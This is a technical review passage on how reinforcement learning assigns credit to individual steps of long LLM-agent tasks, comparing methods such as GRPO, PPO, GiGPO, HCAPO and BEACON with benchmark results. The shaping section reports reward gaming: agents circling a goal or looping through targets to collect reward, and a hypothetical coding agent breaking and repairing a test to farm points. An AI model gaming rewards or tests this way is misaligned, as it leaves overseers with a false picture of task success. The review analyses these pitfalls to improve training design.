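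Giving every action the same credit or blame does more harm when some actions matter much more than others. Choosing the wrong tool can make an attempt fail, while a clumsy closing message usually changes nothing. Consequences also take longer to appear in long tasks. A poor strategy at turn 1 may not cause visible trouble until dozens of turns later, after many reasonable steps.

Exact repetition is difficult even without an environment. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate calculations about the text so far. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compared two ways of resuming a small open model partway through an answer. One restores the stored calculations exactly. The other, which is easier, gives the model the same text again and lets it recompute them, which leads to slightly different numbers. Across 636 estimates of a token's credit, recomputing and restoring disagreed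 33.8% of the time. Two runs that both restored the calculations disagreed 15.1% of the time, so a little over half of the disagreement came from recomputing. Reversals, in which a helpful token appeared harmful or the other way round, were much rarer, at 3.9% between recomputing and restoring and 1.1% between two restored runs.

### Bad decisions, missing information and exploration

When an agent sees only part of its environment, an action that leads to failure may still have been the best one available. Zhang separates three cases. In a decision error, the agent had the information it needed and chose badly, for example by editing the display code after reading a bug report that names the date-handling code. In an information gap, the agent lacked a crucial fact and no available action could have revealed it. In exploration, the agent rightly used a turn to look for information but found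 nothing.

Suppose the agent can search the project's history for an earlier fix. Such a fix exists in three out of ten projects that look the same at this point, and finding it raises the chance of passing from 35% to 85%. In the other seven, the search wastes a turn and lowers the chance to 33%. On average, searching raises the pass rate from 35% to 48.6%, so the agent should search. But anyone who studies a single project without an earlier fix will correctly find that searching slightly lowered the chance of passing there.

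The agent cannot tell the two kinds of project apart beforehand, so it should learn from the average over both. GRPO approximates this when it trains on many projects by adding up their updates. A judge who reviews a single attempt and knows it failed can easily mistake sensible exploration for an error. According to Zhang, most current methods do not distinguish between the two. They base credit on results rather than on how good a decision was given what the agent knew.

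### When a log cannot show whether an action helped

Missing information also limits anyone analysing an attempt afterwards. Zhang proves that a text log may not be enough to tell whether an action's credit is positive or negative, however many attempts the log covers.

The proof uses a hidden fact that is true in half of all attempts. In terms of the repair, suppose a cache of stored files is either stale or fresh. The agent sees which from a screenshot, clears the cache if it is stale and keeps it if it is fresh. Every attempt passes. The log contains the agent's text and actions but no screenshots, so the text before the action looks identical every time. Two different worlds would produce this log:

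| State of the cache | Action in the log | Result in the log | Other action, world 1 | Other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Clear | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fresh | Keep | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In world 1, clearing the cache always works and keeping it works half the time, so clearing is better by 50 percentage points. In world 2, these rates are reversed, so clearing is worse by 50 points. The worlds differ only in what would have happened after actions the agent never took, so more logs of the same kind, or a better analysis of them, would not help tell the worlds apart.

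This result does not mean that GRPO is wrong on average, because GRPO trains on the full input that the agent acted on. The agent picks its action at random given that input, so a hidden fact cannot systematically correlate with any action. In the example, by contrast, the log lacks something that influenced the choice. The proof is a more serious problem for methods in which another model reads a transcript to decide which step was to blame.

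Restoring the environment would show which world the agent is in. A researcher restores everything, including the cache, to its state just before the action, then tries each action from there and lets the same policy finish the attempt. If keeping a stale cache leads to failure, the agent is in world 1. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome between the two runs is an unbiased estimate of the credit, provided that both start from the same state and follow the same rules afterwards. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses the same principle to find the step that caused a failure. The software draws a new action at one step and measures how the results change.

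A restored environment may not match the original exactly. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate graphical programs. It saves the files and the memory of running programs, including the browser, but has to close network connections and open new ones. Its developers compare what the agent sees before and after restoring, but warn that these checks cannot guarantee the environment will behave as the original would have when outside services are involved.

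Even in software repair, a relatively favourable case, some tasks do not give repeatable results. Li and colleagues ran the known correct repair for each candidate task three times, with different random settings and test orders. They discarded tasks whose test results varied, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. In the first collection, common causes included tests that depended on the arbitrary order of items in a set or on an unstated time zone. They also fixed the versions of all downloadable packages so that repeat runs would install the same software.

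### The echo trap

Surveys often cite *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence of how training on a single final score can affect an agent. *RAGEN* trained small Qwen models in four environments with both PPO and GRPO. The agents had at most five turns and ten actions per attempt, and each training step used 16 attempts at each of eight tasks.

| Environment | Task | Reward | Course of training |
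|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose once between two options | Always 0.15, or 1 with a 25% chance | Early gains, then collapse |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets without getting them stuck | +10 for finishing, +1 or −1 per box, −0.1 per action | Early gains, then collapse |
| Frozen Lake | Cross a slippery grid where two moves in three go astray | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | Collapse with PPO, more stable with GRPO |
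| WebShop | Find and buy a product that fits a request | Based on a suitable purchase | Fast improvement, no collapse |

In the Bandit task, the agent at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names, Dragon and Phoenix, might mean. By step 150, it was repeating nearly the same sentence about choosing Dragon, with no justification. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the echo trap. They suggest that training amplified rewarded shortcuts and suppressed the alternatives.

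Signs of the collapse appeared before the average reward fell. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until step 90. In the Bandit task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, the reward peaked at step 120, and the size of the updates spiked at step 170. After such a spike, the agents rarely recovered.

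Reasoning also became shorter, falling in Sokoban from an average of 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 steps. The researchers presume that a sparse, delayed reward often fails to distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error, because they found agents that earned high rewards after incoherent or invented reasoning. If so, credit assignment fails within each turn as well as between turns.

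The experiment is weak evidence that long attempts caused the collapse. Training also collapsed on the Bandit task, which has only one turn and so no other turns to blur the signal. No attempt in any environment was long by the standards of software work, and the models trained on the three simple tasks had only half a billion parameters. Some of the loss of variety was also learning, because Dragon gives a higher reward on average. Zhang treats the echo trap as evidence of one way training can fail and does not derive a general law about horizons from it.

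In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation. They found agents whose reasoning still looked varied but no longer depended on the task. To detect this, they measured how likely the model would have been to write a given piece of reasoning for each of the other tasks in the batch. If it was about equally likely for all of them, the reasoning had become a template. This measure of task dependence had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while the usual measures of variety had slightly negative correlations.

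The researchers attribute the templates to groups of attempts with similar rewards. Such groups produce small advantages, so they push the model only weakly towards better performance. But training often includes additional terms that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its output varied, and the strength of these terms does not depend on the rewards. When most groups have similar rewards, these terms dominate the update and favour varied, fluent text whether or not it fits the task. A group with identical rewards can therefore do harm when such terms are present, even though its advantages are all zero.

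Both studies found that training went better when it used only the tasks with the most varied results. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the attempts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. This explanation requires only that attempts at the same task earn similar rewards, which can happen in a task of any length, including the one-turn Bandit.

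## Working out each step's credit from final results

Working out an action's credit means comparing average results over many possible continuations of the task, but each attempt follows only one. To estimate these averages from pass-or-fail results alone, researchers train a second model to predict the result, run extra attempts from the middle of a task, or compare attempts that the agent has already made.

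### Predicting the result partway through

If a critic's prediction of the final reward rises after a turn, the turn probably helped. The temporal-difference error measures this change:

**δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)**

Here V(sₜ) is the prediction before turn t, V(sₜ₊₁) is the prediction after it, and rₜ is any reward that arrives at that turn. In a pass-or-fail task, rₜ is zero until the end. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. In temporal-difference learning, the same quantity also trains the critic, moving its prediction for each turn towards its prediction for the next. Only the last prediction is trained directly on the actual result, so the effect of the result spreads backward through the turns over many attempts.

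Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses, adds up these changes from turn t onward and gives later ones less weight:

**Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …**

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. Take the version of the 50-turn calendar repair in which only the choice at turn 3 matters. A perfect critic predicts a reward of 0.35 before that turn and 0.6 after the right choice. It keeps predicting 0.6 until the tests run, when the result turns out 0.4 higher or 0.6 lower. With γ = 1, the right choice at turn 3 receives these advantages:

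| λ | If the attempt passes | If the attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.95 | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| 1 | +0.65 | −0.35 |

With an accurate critic, the right choice gets its true credit at λ = 0 even if the attempt later fails. At λ = 1, it gets the same credit as under GRPO without the division. But a critic that wrongly predicts 0.35 after either choice would give turn 3 no credit at λ = 0, so the agent would not learn which choice is right. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, and its errors add noise without changing the average direction of the update. Raising λ from 0 towards 1 therefore makes the credit depend less on the critic's accuracy but more on what happens later in the attempt.

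PPO for language models usually treats every token as a separate action. At about 2,000 tokens a turn, a λ of 0.95 per token gives the next turn practically no weight, so a turn's credit depends almost entirely on the critic. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, treat the whole response as one action. Their critic makes one prediction per turn, just after reading the environment's latest output, and every token of the response gets the same advantage. They argue that a token-level critic has to learn from two very different kinds of change, because text grows one token at a time within a response, but a whole block of tool output arrives at once between responses. The turn-level version needs no more computation than the token-level one.

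ArCHer, an earlier method (2024), also has a turn-level critic but updates the agent token by token. Its critic can learn from attempts made by older versions of the agent, which reduces the need to run new ones. Zhang reports that in ArCHer's experiments, ordinary PPO with one final reward failed to learn effective behaviour over many turns, while ArCHer succeeded.

A critic is often about as large as the agent, and rare rewards give it little to learn from. Evidence is mixed on whether it is worth training. In the *Turn-PPO* experiments, on simulated shopping and the box-pushing game Sokoban, PPO, which uses a critic, was more stable than GRPO, which often collapsed abruptly. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for PPO, taken from earlier work. On the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, a 1.5-billion-parameter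 model solved 54% after PPO and 73% after GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO was slightly ahead, at 80% to 78%.

### Restarting from the middle

VinePPO, a 2025 method for mathematical reasoning, runs several continuations from an intermediate point and uses their average result in place of the critic's prediction. According to Zhang, it did better than PPO with a critic on GSM8K and MATH.

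Precise averages need many continuations. Eight continuations from just before turn 3 of the calendar repair and eight from just after the right choice would give an estimated credit of +0.25 with a standard error of 0.24. Reducing that error to 0.05 would take nearly 190 continuations from each point. Scoring a single 100,000-token attempt with even eight continuations from each of its 50 turns would take 400 partial attempts, or about 20 million tokens.

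Restarting a mathematical solution partway through takes little more than the text so far, but each continuation of a code repair needs its own copy of the files and running programs as they were at that turn, and must wait for its own searches and test runs. On a live website, an agent can't undo a sent email or a purchase before the next continuation.

Several methods reduce the computation needed by branching less often. Zhang describes two, both for reasoning rather than agents. SPO estimates values only at the boundaries between stretches of reasoning, and TEMPO branches at decision points and passes the average results back up the tree. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, the software-repair study described above, branches at no more than four turns per attempt. This keeps the computation manageable, but the researchers must choose the turns before they know which ones matter.

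### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GiGPO, published in 2025, avoids extra attempts by looking for places where the existing ones cross. If several attempts at a task reach exactly the same state, such as the same web page or the same position in a simulated kitchen, then what they did next is a small experiment. The method compares the later results of all visits to that state. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, write its advantage for one turn as:

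**A = (GRPO's advantage) + ω · (G − mean of G at this state) / (standard deviation of G at this state)**

G is the attempt's reward from that turn onward, usually discounted so that a quicker success counts for more. The weight ω sets how much the comparison at the shared state counts.

Suppose an agent in a simulated home has to put a clean mug in a cupboard and makes eight attempts. Four go to the kitchen counter and pick up a dirty mug. Two of these wash it and pass, while the other two put it away dirty and fail. The remaining four attempts start in the bedroom, find no mug and fail. With ω = 1 and no discount, the numbers are:

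| Action | Attempts | Pass rate afterwards | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the counter, later pass | 2 | 50% | +1.73 | +3.46 |
| Go to the counter, later fail | 2 | 50% | −0.58 | −1.15 |
| Go to the bedroom | 4 | 0% | −0.58 | −1.15 |
| Wash the mug | 2 | 100% | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Put the mug away dirty | 2 | 0% | −0.58 | −1.58 |

GiGPO assigns credit for the second decision more accurately. Only four attempts held the dirty mug, and half of them passed, so failing from there is further below average than failing from the start. Putting the mug away dirty therefore gets a larger penalty than any other action. GiGPO adds no information about the first decision, because all eight attempts share the starting state and comparing them there repeats GRPO's comparison. Going to the counter still gets a penalty in the two attempts that later failed.

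GiGPO needs very little extra computation and solves many more ALFWorld tasks than GRPO. In the figures that Tan and colleagues reproduce, GiGPO solved 86.7% of tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 90.8% with the larger one, while GRPO solved 72.8% and 77.6%.

GiGPO depends on states that repeat, though. States repeat often in a simulated kitchen with a fixed list of objects, but two agents searching the web rarely see exactly the same text. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared GiGPO with GRPO on web research. GiGPO did better with a 32-billion-parameter model but slightly worse with an 8-billion-parameter one. A third model scored 23.4% on GAIA's research questions before any training, 34.3% after training with GRPO and 13.3% after training with GiGPO.

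States that look the same can also differ in important ways. One agent may reach the counter with 40 turns left and another with two, or one may already have found that the cupboard is locked. In *SHADOW*, Liu, Lu and Yang (2026) warn that matching such states produces misleading comparisons, and they group states only if they also behave alike. Stricter matching leaves fewer attempts in each group, which makes comparisons noisier.

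### Looking back from the result

Hindsight methods turn the question around. Instead of asking how an action changed the chance of a pass, they ask how much more likely the action looks once it is known that the attempt passed. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed this in 2019. For an action a in state s, the hindsight ratio is:

**ρ = h(a | s, pass) / π(a | s)**

The ratio is the probability that the agent took the action, given that the attempt passed, divided by the probability that it takes the action at all. In the calendar repair, the agent makes the right choice at turn 3 half the time, but 86% of passing attempts contain it. The right choice has a ratio of 1.71, and the wrong choice has a ratio of 0.29. Multiplying each ratio by the overall pass rate of 0.35 gives the pass rates after the right and wrong choices, 0.6 and 0.1. If a turn makes no difference to the result, each possible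 action has a ratio of 1.

The original method trains an additional model to estimate h, which is difficult when an action can be any piece of text. Tan and colleagues' method, HCAPO, uses the agent itself to estimate h. After a successful attempt, the training program puts the outcome into the agent's input and measures the probability the agent now assigns to each action it took. This takes one pass over existing text and adds about 8% to the training time. The program turns the probabilities into ratios, multiplies them by the discounted reward, and adds the standardized result to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts it discards negative corrections, so hindsight can raise a turn's credit but not lower it.

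In theory, a turn's hindsight probability should be divided by the agent's original probability of the same action. HCAPO instead divides it by the average hindsight probability of all the turns in the attempt. Suppose an attempt has two turns. One is a routine message that the agent would write with probability 0.9 whatever the result. The other is an unusual search whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4 once the agent knows that it passed. The true ratios are 1 for the message and 2 for the search, so the search deserves the credit. HCAPO's ratios are 1.38 and 0.62, so it favours the message because it was more predictable. HCAPO also can't distinguish between the turns of a failed attempt, because the reward of zero removes the differences between them.

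Even so, HCAPO solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. On WebShop, its successful agents became more direct, and the average attempt fell to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a small model may judge its own actions poorly, and that adding the outcome to the input puts the agent in a situation it does not normally face.

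Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model anything. By Bayes' rule, the hindsight ratio equals the pass rate after the action divided by the pass rate before it. If an action always leads to the same next state, and the chance of a pass depends only on the current state, this becomes:

**ρ = Φ(next state) / Φ(current state)**

Φ is the chance of passing the task from a given state. GraphHCA merges identical states from all attempts at a task into one network. It then works backward from the end, setting each state's Φ to the average Φ of the states that followed it. A discount of 0.95 per step reduces an action's credit if it leads to a detour. The method takes the logarithm of each ratio, standardizes it among actions taken from the same state, and adds it to GRPO's advantage.

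In the mug example, ignoring the discount, Φ is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 with the dirty mug in hand and 0 in the bedroom. Going to the counter from the start doubles the chance of a pass, so it gets +1 in all four attempts that went there, while going to the bedroom gets −1. In the two counter attempts that later failed, going to the counter now gets a total of −0.58 + 1 = +0.42. GraphHCA can therefore reward a good early decision in an attempt that went wrong later, which GiGPO could not do here.

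The extra calculation took 0.06% of the training time. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA solved 95.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 91.0% for GraphGPO, which rates a state by the shortest route to success that any attempt found from there. When Zhu and colleagues changed GraphHCA to use the best continuation instead of the average, its score fell to 90.1%. Using only the best continuation ignores failed attempts from the same state, so one lucky route is enough to make that state look good.

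GraphHCA needs repeated states as much as GiGPO does, and its formula assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. If the agent runs the same download command in two attempts, and it succeeds in one but times out in the other, the successful command gets more credit because it leads to a better state.

The result alone can't separate luck from skill in any of these methods. The hindsight ratio is the pass rate after an action divided by the pass rate before it, so calculating it requires the same pass rates that already give the action's credit. If an agent skips its tests and happens to pass, the record of that success doesn't show how often skipping tests leads to failure. HCAPO fills this gap with the model's estimate of which actions fit a success, and GraphHCA fills it with pass rates from eight attempts. If only one of the eight attempts includes an action,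 and that attempt happens to pass, GraphHCA estimates that the action always leads to success, apart from the discount.

### Turns that the agent cites

Self-Credit, which Meta published in October 2026, starts from the agent's own account of which turns mattered. Whenever the record reaches 16,384 tokens, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. It must end each summary by citing the decisive turns, usually two to five. It also writes a summary at the end of the task, so that it can cite later turns too.

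An agent that earned credit for every turn it cited could simply cite everything. Self-Credit therefore checks the citations against the other 15 attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same action if the documents they returned overlap by at least 60%, and two page visits as the same if they opened the same document. Each cited turn then gets a weight, which multiplies GRPO's advantage:

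| Attempts that cite a matching turn | Weight if this attempt passed | Weight if this attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more that passed, none that failed | 2.5 | – |
| Two or more that failed, none that passed | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| Some that passed and some that failed | 1 | 1 |
| Only this attempt | 1.5 | 1 |

Uncited turns keep a weight of 1. The weights can make an advantage larger but never change its sign, so a useful search in a failed attempt still gets a penalty. The rules also assume that each turn contributes independently. Yin and colleagues accept that this is only approximately true, because opening a document depends on the search that found it.

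They trained agents on 747 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and tested them on another 83. The table gives the percentage answered correctly.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 | 38.2 |
| SUPO (summaries, same credit for all turns) | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| ECHO (agent selects which turns to keep) | 32.1 | 41.4 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 |

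Self-Credit beat the strongest alternatives by 8.5 and 5.6 points. SUPO is the most informative comparison because it also writes summaries but does not use them to assign credit. Based on this comparison, writing summaries accounts for about a third of Self-Credit's improvement over GRPO with the smaller model and about a quarter with the larger one.

The citations alone did not help the smaller model. When Yin and colleagues removed the checks against other attempts and raised the weight of every cited turn in successful attempts, the model scored 28.9%, less than with SUPO. Removing the penalty for repeated failures hurt the model most, lowering its score to 26.5% and making it search excessively instead of settling on an answer. The checks alone were not enough either. The model scored 27.7% with the checks applied to all turns and 32.5% with them applied to randomly chosen turns.

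The citations were reasonably good. Yin and colleagues compared them with the turns whose searches had found a document containing the answer, using a score that penalizes both missed turns and unnecessary ones. The larger model scored 59.7 out of 100, compared with 43.1 for citing every turn and 32.8 for citing turns at random. This test counts only searches that found the answer, so it gives no credit for a search that usefully ruled something out.

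### The problem of lucky actions

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* criticizes GiGPO for relying on comparisons that rest on very few attempts. In its example, eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those pass. The eighth takes action B and passes. GiGPO's comparison at that state gives +0.38 to each attempt that passed and −2.65 to the one that failed. Action B therefore gets +0.38, while action A averages −0.05, although six passes out of seven are much better evidence than one out of one.

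This happens more often as an agent improves, because it settles on one action in most states and only occasionally tries others. Li and colleagues call such an uneven state a divergent anchor. Divergent anchors rose from 9% to 28% of shared states during training, and rewards began to swing up and down late in the run.

The example covers only the case where the rare action, B, passes. If B had failed, it would have received −1.73, a penalty far larger than its reward for passing. A bad action that the agent rarely tries will therefore tend to lose credit over many updates, even though it gains some whenever it passes by chance. The problem is mostly noise, but it can still do damage if the agent changes its behaviour before the noise averages out.

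The authors' remedy, ECPO, first pulls the average result of each action towards the average for the state:

**adjusted average = (n · action's average + κ · state's average) / (n + κ)**

Here n is the number of times attempts took the action, and κ is 2. Action B's average falls from 1 to 0.917, while action A's barely changes, from 0.857 to 0.861. ECPO then divides by the spread of the adjusted averages. That spread has shrunk too, so in this example the division cancels most of the benefit, and action B ends up with +1.34.

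A second part of ECPO calculates how much of the variation in results comes from the choice of action and how much occurs among attempts that took the same action. In the example, the choice explains only 2% of the variation, so ECPO multiplies the step credit by about 0.02. This leaves action B with a step credit of less than +0.03, and the update relies almost entirely on GRPO's advantage.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO raised GiGPO's success rate from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. Either part of ECPO alone gave a little under half of the ALFWorld gain. With the larger model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. Making more attempts per task also reduces the problem directly. Going from four attempts to eight improved GiGPO by 15.6 points on ALFWorld, three times as much as ECPO did at eight attempts, but it requires running the agent twice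 as many times.

Another response is to vary how much each turn relies on step credit. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which mixes the two signals:

**A = (1 − w) · (advantage of the whole attempt) + w · (advantage at the shared state)**

The weight w depends on how surprising the agent's response was, measured by the average improbability of its tokens relative to the rest of the attempt. It is 0.75 for a typical turn and reaches 1 for a turn twice as surprising as average. The reasoning is that an uncertain agent is choosing between actions that differ, so finer credit is more useful there. In a test on 64 states, repeated samples led to different actions more often on the more surprising turns.

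GACA solved 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks with the small model. The whole-attempt advantage alone solved 85.9%, the step advantage alone 84.6%, and the best fixed mixture of the two 93.1%. Shuffling GACA's weights among the turns of each attempt lowered its success rate to 88.5%.

GACA relies more on step credit when an action is surprising, as rare actions usually are, whereas ECPO treats step credit as least reliable for rare actions. Both papers report clear improvements over GiGPO on the same tasks. At least one method probably works for reasons other than the one its developers give, but we cannot tell which from their success rates.

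### How good the evidence is

Most of these methods have been tested on a narrow range of models and tasks. ECPO, HCAPO, GraphHCA, GACA and SHADOW have all been tested on ALFWorld and WebShop with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps, and WebShop attempts usually last fewer than ten. ALFWorld also leaves little room to compare methods, since the larger model solves about 97% or more of its tasks with either GraphHCA or GACA.

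Results for the same method differ widely between papers. The table shows success rates on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Paper | GRPO | GiGPO | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECPO | 52.6 | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| HCAPO | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| GACA | 56.8 | 67.4 | 81.0 |
| GraphHCA | 64.1 | 74.2 | 81.3 |

GRPO's score varies by 11.5 points, about as much as the improvements the papers report. GiGPO scores higher in the GraphHCA paper than ECPO does in its own paper. With the larger model, plain GRPO reaches 75.4% in the GraphHCA paper, more than the 73.8% that the HCAPO paper reported as an improvement over GRPO. The HCAPO and GACA papers also take their GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier publications, so differences in software or settings can look like differences between methods.

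Training budgets differ too. GACA's developers trained for up to 300 updates, tested the small model every five, and reported the best version, from update 275. The model had reached 92.2% after 150 updates, the length of GraphHCA's training. In the Self-Credit comparison, agents trained with GRPO used 11 to 13 turns per question, while those trained with Self-Credit used 38 or 39. Some of that difference is a benefit of the method, since summaries let an agent keep going, but the better agents also did about three times as much work.

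The error margins are hard to compare. GraphHCA averages over three random seeds for each training method. GACA's margins come from testing a single trained model three times, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large. Self-Credit uses three seeds, but its test has only 83 questions. A lead of 5.6 points is fewer than five questions, and a different sample of 83 would typically shift a score near 47% by about five points. Testing every method on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty from comparisons between them.

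Few of the papers check whether their methods assign credit correctly. They report that agents improved, but a method can also improve agents by changing the size of the updates or encouraging shorter attempts. Zhang treats critics, the agent's own probabilities and similar signals as predictions rather than measurements of cause and effect, unless researchers compare them with what happens when the agent restarts from a restored state. Zhang also asks for comparisons that use the same model, data and number of attempts.

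It is fairly well established that assigning credit to each step works better than plain GRPO in small simulated worlds where states repeat. It is unclear which method of assigning this credit works best, or how much of the gain carries over to longer tasks. None of these experiments trained an agent on software repair, where two agents that have edited different lines may never be in the same state again.

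## Rewarding partial progress

When every attempt at a task fails, methods that compare final results have no success to trace back to individual steps. A designer can instead reward partial progress, which is known as reward shaping. Failed attempts often make such progress. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with GRPO on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Throughout training, 39% to 47% of attempts completed at least one subgoal but failed the task, and they received the same zero reward as attempts that completed none.

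### The bicycle that went in circles

Rewarding progress can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), when the agent earned reward for moving closer to the goal instead of for reaching it, it learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving.

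Suppose the agent gets one point for each metre it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and gets 100 points for arriving. A loop that takes it 10 metres closer and 10 metres back earns 10 points, so 11 loops are worth more than arriving. If attempts can last that long, circling is the better policy under this reward, and more training will not correct it. A racing agent described in the same paper earned points for hitting targets along the track, and it similarly learned to drive in circles through the same targets without finishing the lap.

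One response is to give each bonus only once. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent received early rewards within 200 metres of its destination, but only once per location and only while it was getting closer. This stopped the agent from repeatedly collecting rewards near the goal, although a longer route could still earn slightly more than a shorter one.

### Potential-based shaping

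In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed a more general solution, which charges the agent for moving backward as much as it pays for moving forward. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, as a rough estimate of progress. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains, the extra reward for going from state s to state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

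**F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

The table applies this to the calendar repair, with invented potentials and γ = 1:

| Event | Potential afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task starts | 0 | – |
| Agent reproduces the error | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Agent finds the faulty function | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Agent writes a correct fix | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Agent breaks the fix by accident | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Agent restores the fix | 0.8 | +0.4 |
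| Task ends | 0 | −0.8 |

The extra rewards add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing from breaking the fix and restoring it. This holds for any path, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over an attempt of T steps, everything cancels except the two ends:

**total extra reward = γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start)**

If Φ(end) is zero, the total is −Φ(start), which is the same for every attempt from the same starting point, so the best policy stays the best. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in at least some tasks.

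The guarantee holds only if the potential depends on the current state alone, the formula uses the same discount as the training, and the potential has the same value at every ending, whether the attempt passes, fails or runs out of time. Without the last row of the table, an agent could write a good fix, fail the task for some other reason and keep 0.8. If γ is below 1, the value at the end must be zero, because the effect of any other constant would depend on the attempt's length.

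Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. Wiewiora proved that, for a family of algorithms that learn a value for each action in each state, potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect as using the potentials as initial values. Depending on how good the potential is, shaping can speed learning up or slow it down.

Because of this cancellation, potential-based shaping also has no effect on plain GRPO. GRPO compares the total rewards of attempts that start from the same state, and shaping changes all those totals by the same amount, so if every attempt fails, the advantages are still zero. Shaping can help only if the training method credits turns separately, for example with a critic and a low λ, so that the +0.2 for finding the function counts at the turn where the agent found it. A designer who wants to train on failed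 attempts by comparing their total rewards has to give up the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

### Tests, subgoals and database fields

For agents, the natural measures of progress are the share of tests passed and the number of subgoals reached or database fields set correctly. A designer can turn any of these into a potential, or use it as a graded final reward instead of pass or fail.

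The share of tests passed can overstate progress. If 38 of the calendar library's 40 tests pass before the agent does anything, an agent that changes nothing scores 95%. It makes more sense to count only the two failing tests and to require that the others keep passing. Rewarding each newly passing test during the attempt, without penalizing newly failing ones, would recreate the bicycle problem, because the agent could break and repair the same test repeatedly.

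Equal weights can also mislead. If an agent has to set the date, seat and passenger name in a booking, getting only the date and seat right earns two-thirds of the reward. But a ticket in the wrong name may be useless to the customer.

### Milestones in BEACON

BEACON, a method from Wang and colleagues, extends GRPO with rewards for subgoals. A program looks for these milestones in the environment's output. In ALFWorld, a milestone might be picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, it is moving to a page closer to the right product. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science experiments, the output explicitly identifies the subgoals.

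BEACON then cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones. Every action in a completed segment earns a reward that shrinks with its distance from the milestone:

**r = R · γ^(steps left until the milestone)**

R is the reward for the milestone, and γ is 0.95. Actions after the last milestone get no reward. For each segment, BEACON calculates the average reward per step across the attempts at the same task that reached the same milestone. It subtracts this average from each reward in the segment and adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

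Suppose two of eight attempts pick up the mug, one after four steps and the other after eight. With R = 1, the segment credits are:

| | First action | Last action | Average over the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in hand after 4 steps | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Mug in hand after 8 steps | −0.19 | +0.12 | −0.04 |

These credits are the same whether or not the attempts later succeed, so a mistake in washing the mug does not affect the credit for finding it. Separating the credits is fair only if the way the agent reached a milestone does not affect the rest of the task. Wang and colleagues accept that this is only approximately true. For example, an agent that took too long to find the mug has little time left to wash it.

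Under this formula, segment credits average zero over the attempts that reached the milestone, and attempts that never reached it get no segment credit. BEACON therefore favours faster routes and the actions just before a milestone, rather than giving a simple bonus for reaching one. It also scores an action only by how soon a milestone followed, so a pointless action just before picking up the mug gets almost as much credit as the pick-up.

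BEACON still outperformed GRPO and GiGPO in the experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with BEACON solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 86.1% for GiGPO. On ScienceWorld, where attempts often exceed 30 steps, it solved 45.3%, compared with 21.1% for GRPO and 25.8% for GiGPO. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.3% of ScienceWorld tasks with BEACON, 49.1% with GRPO and 53.4% with GiGPO.

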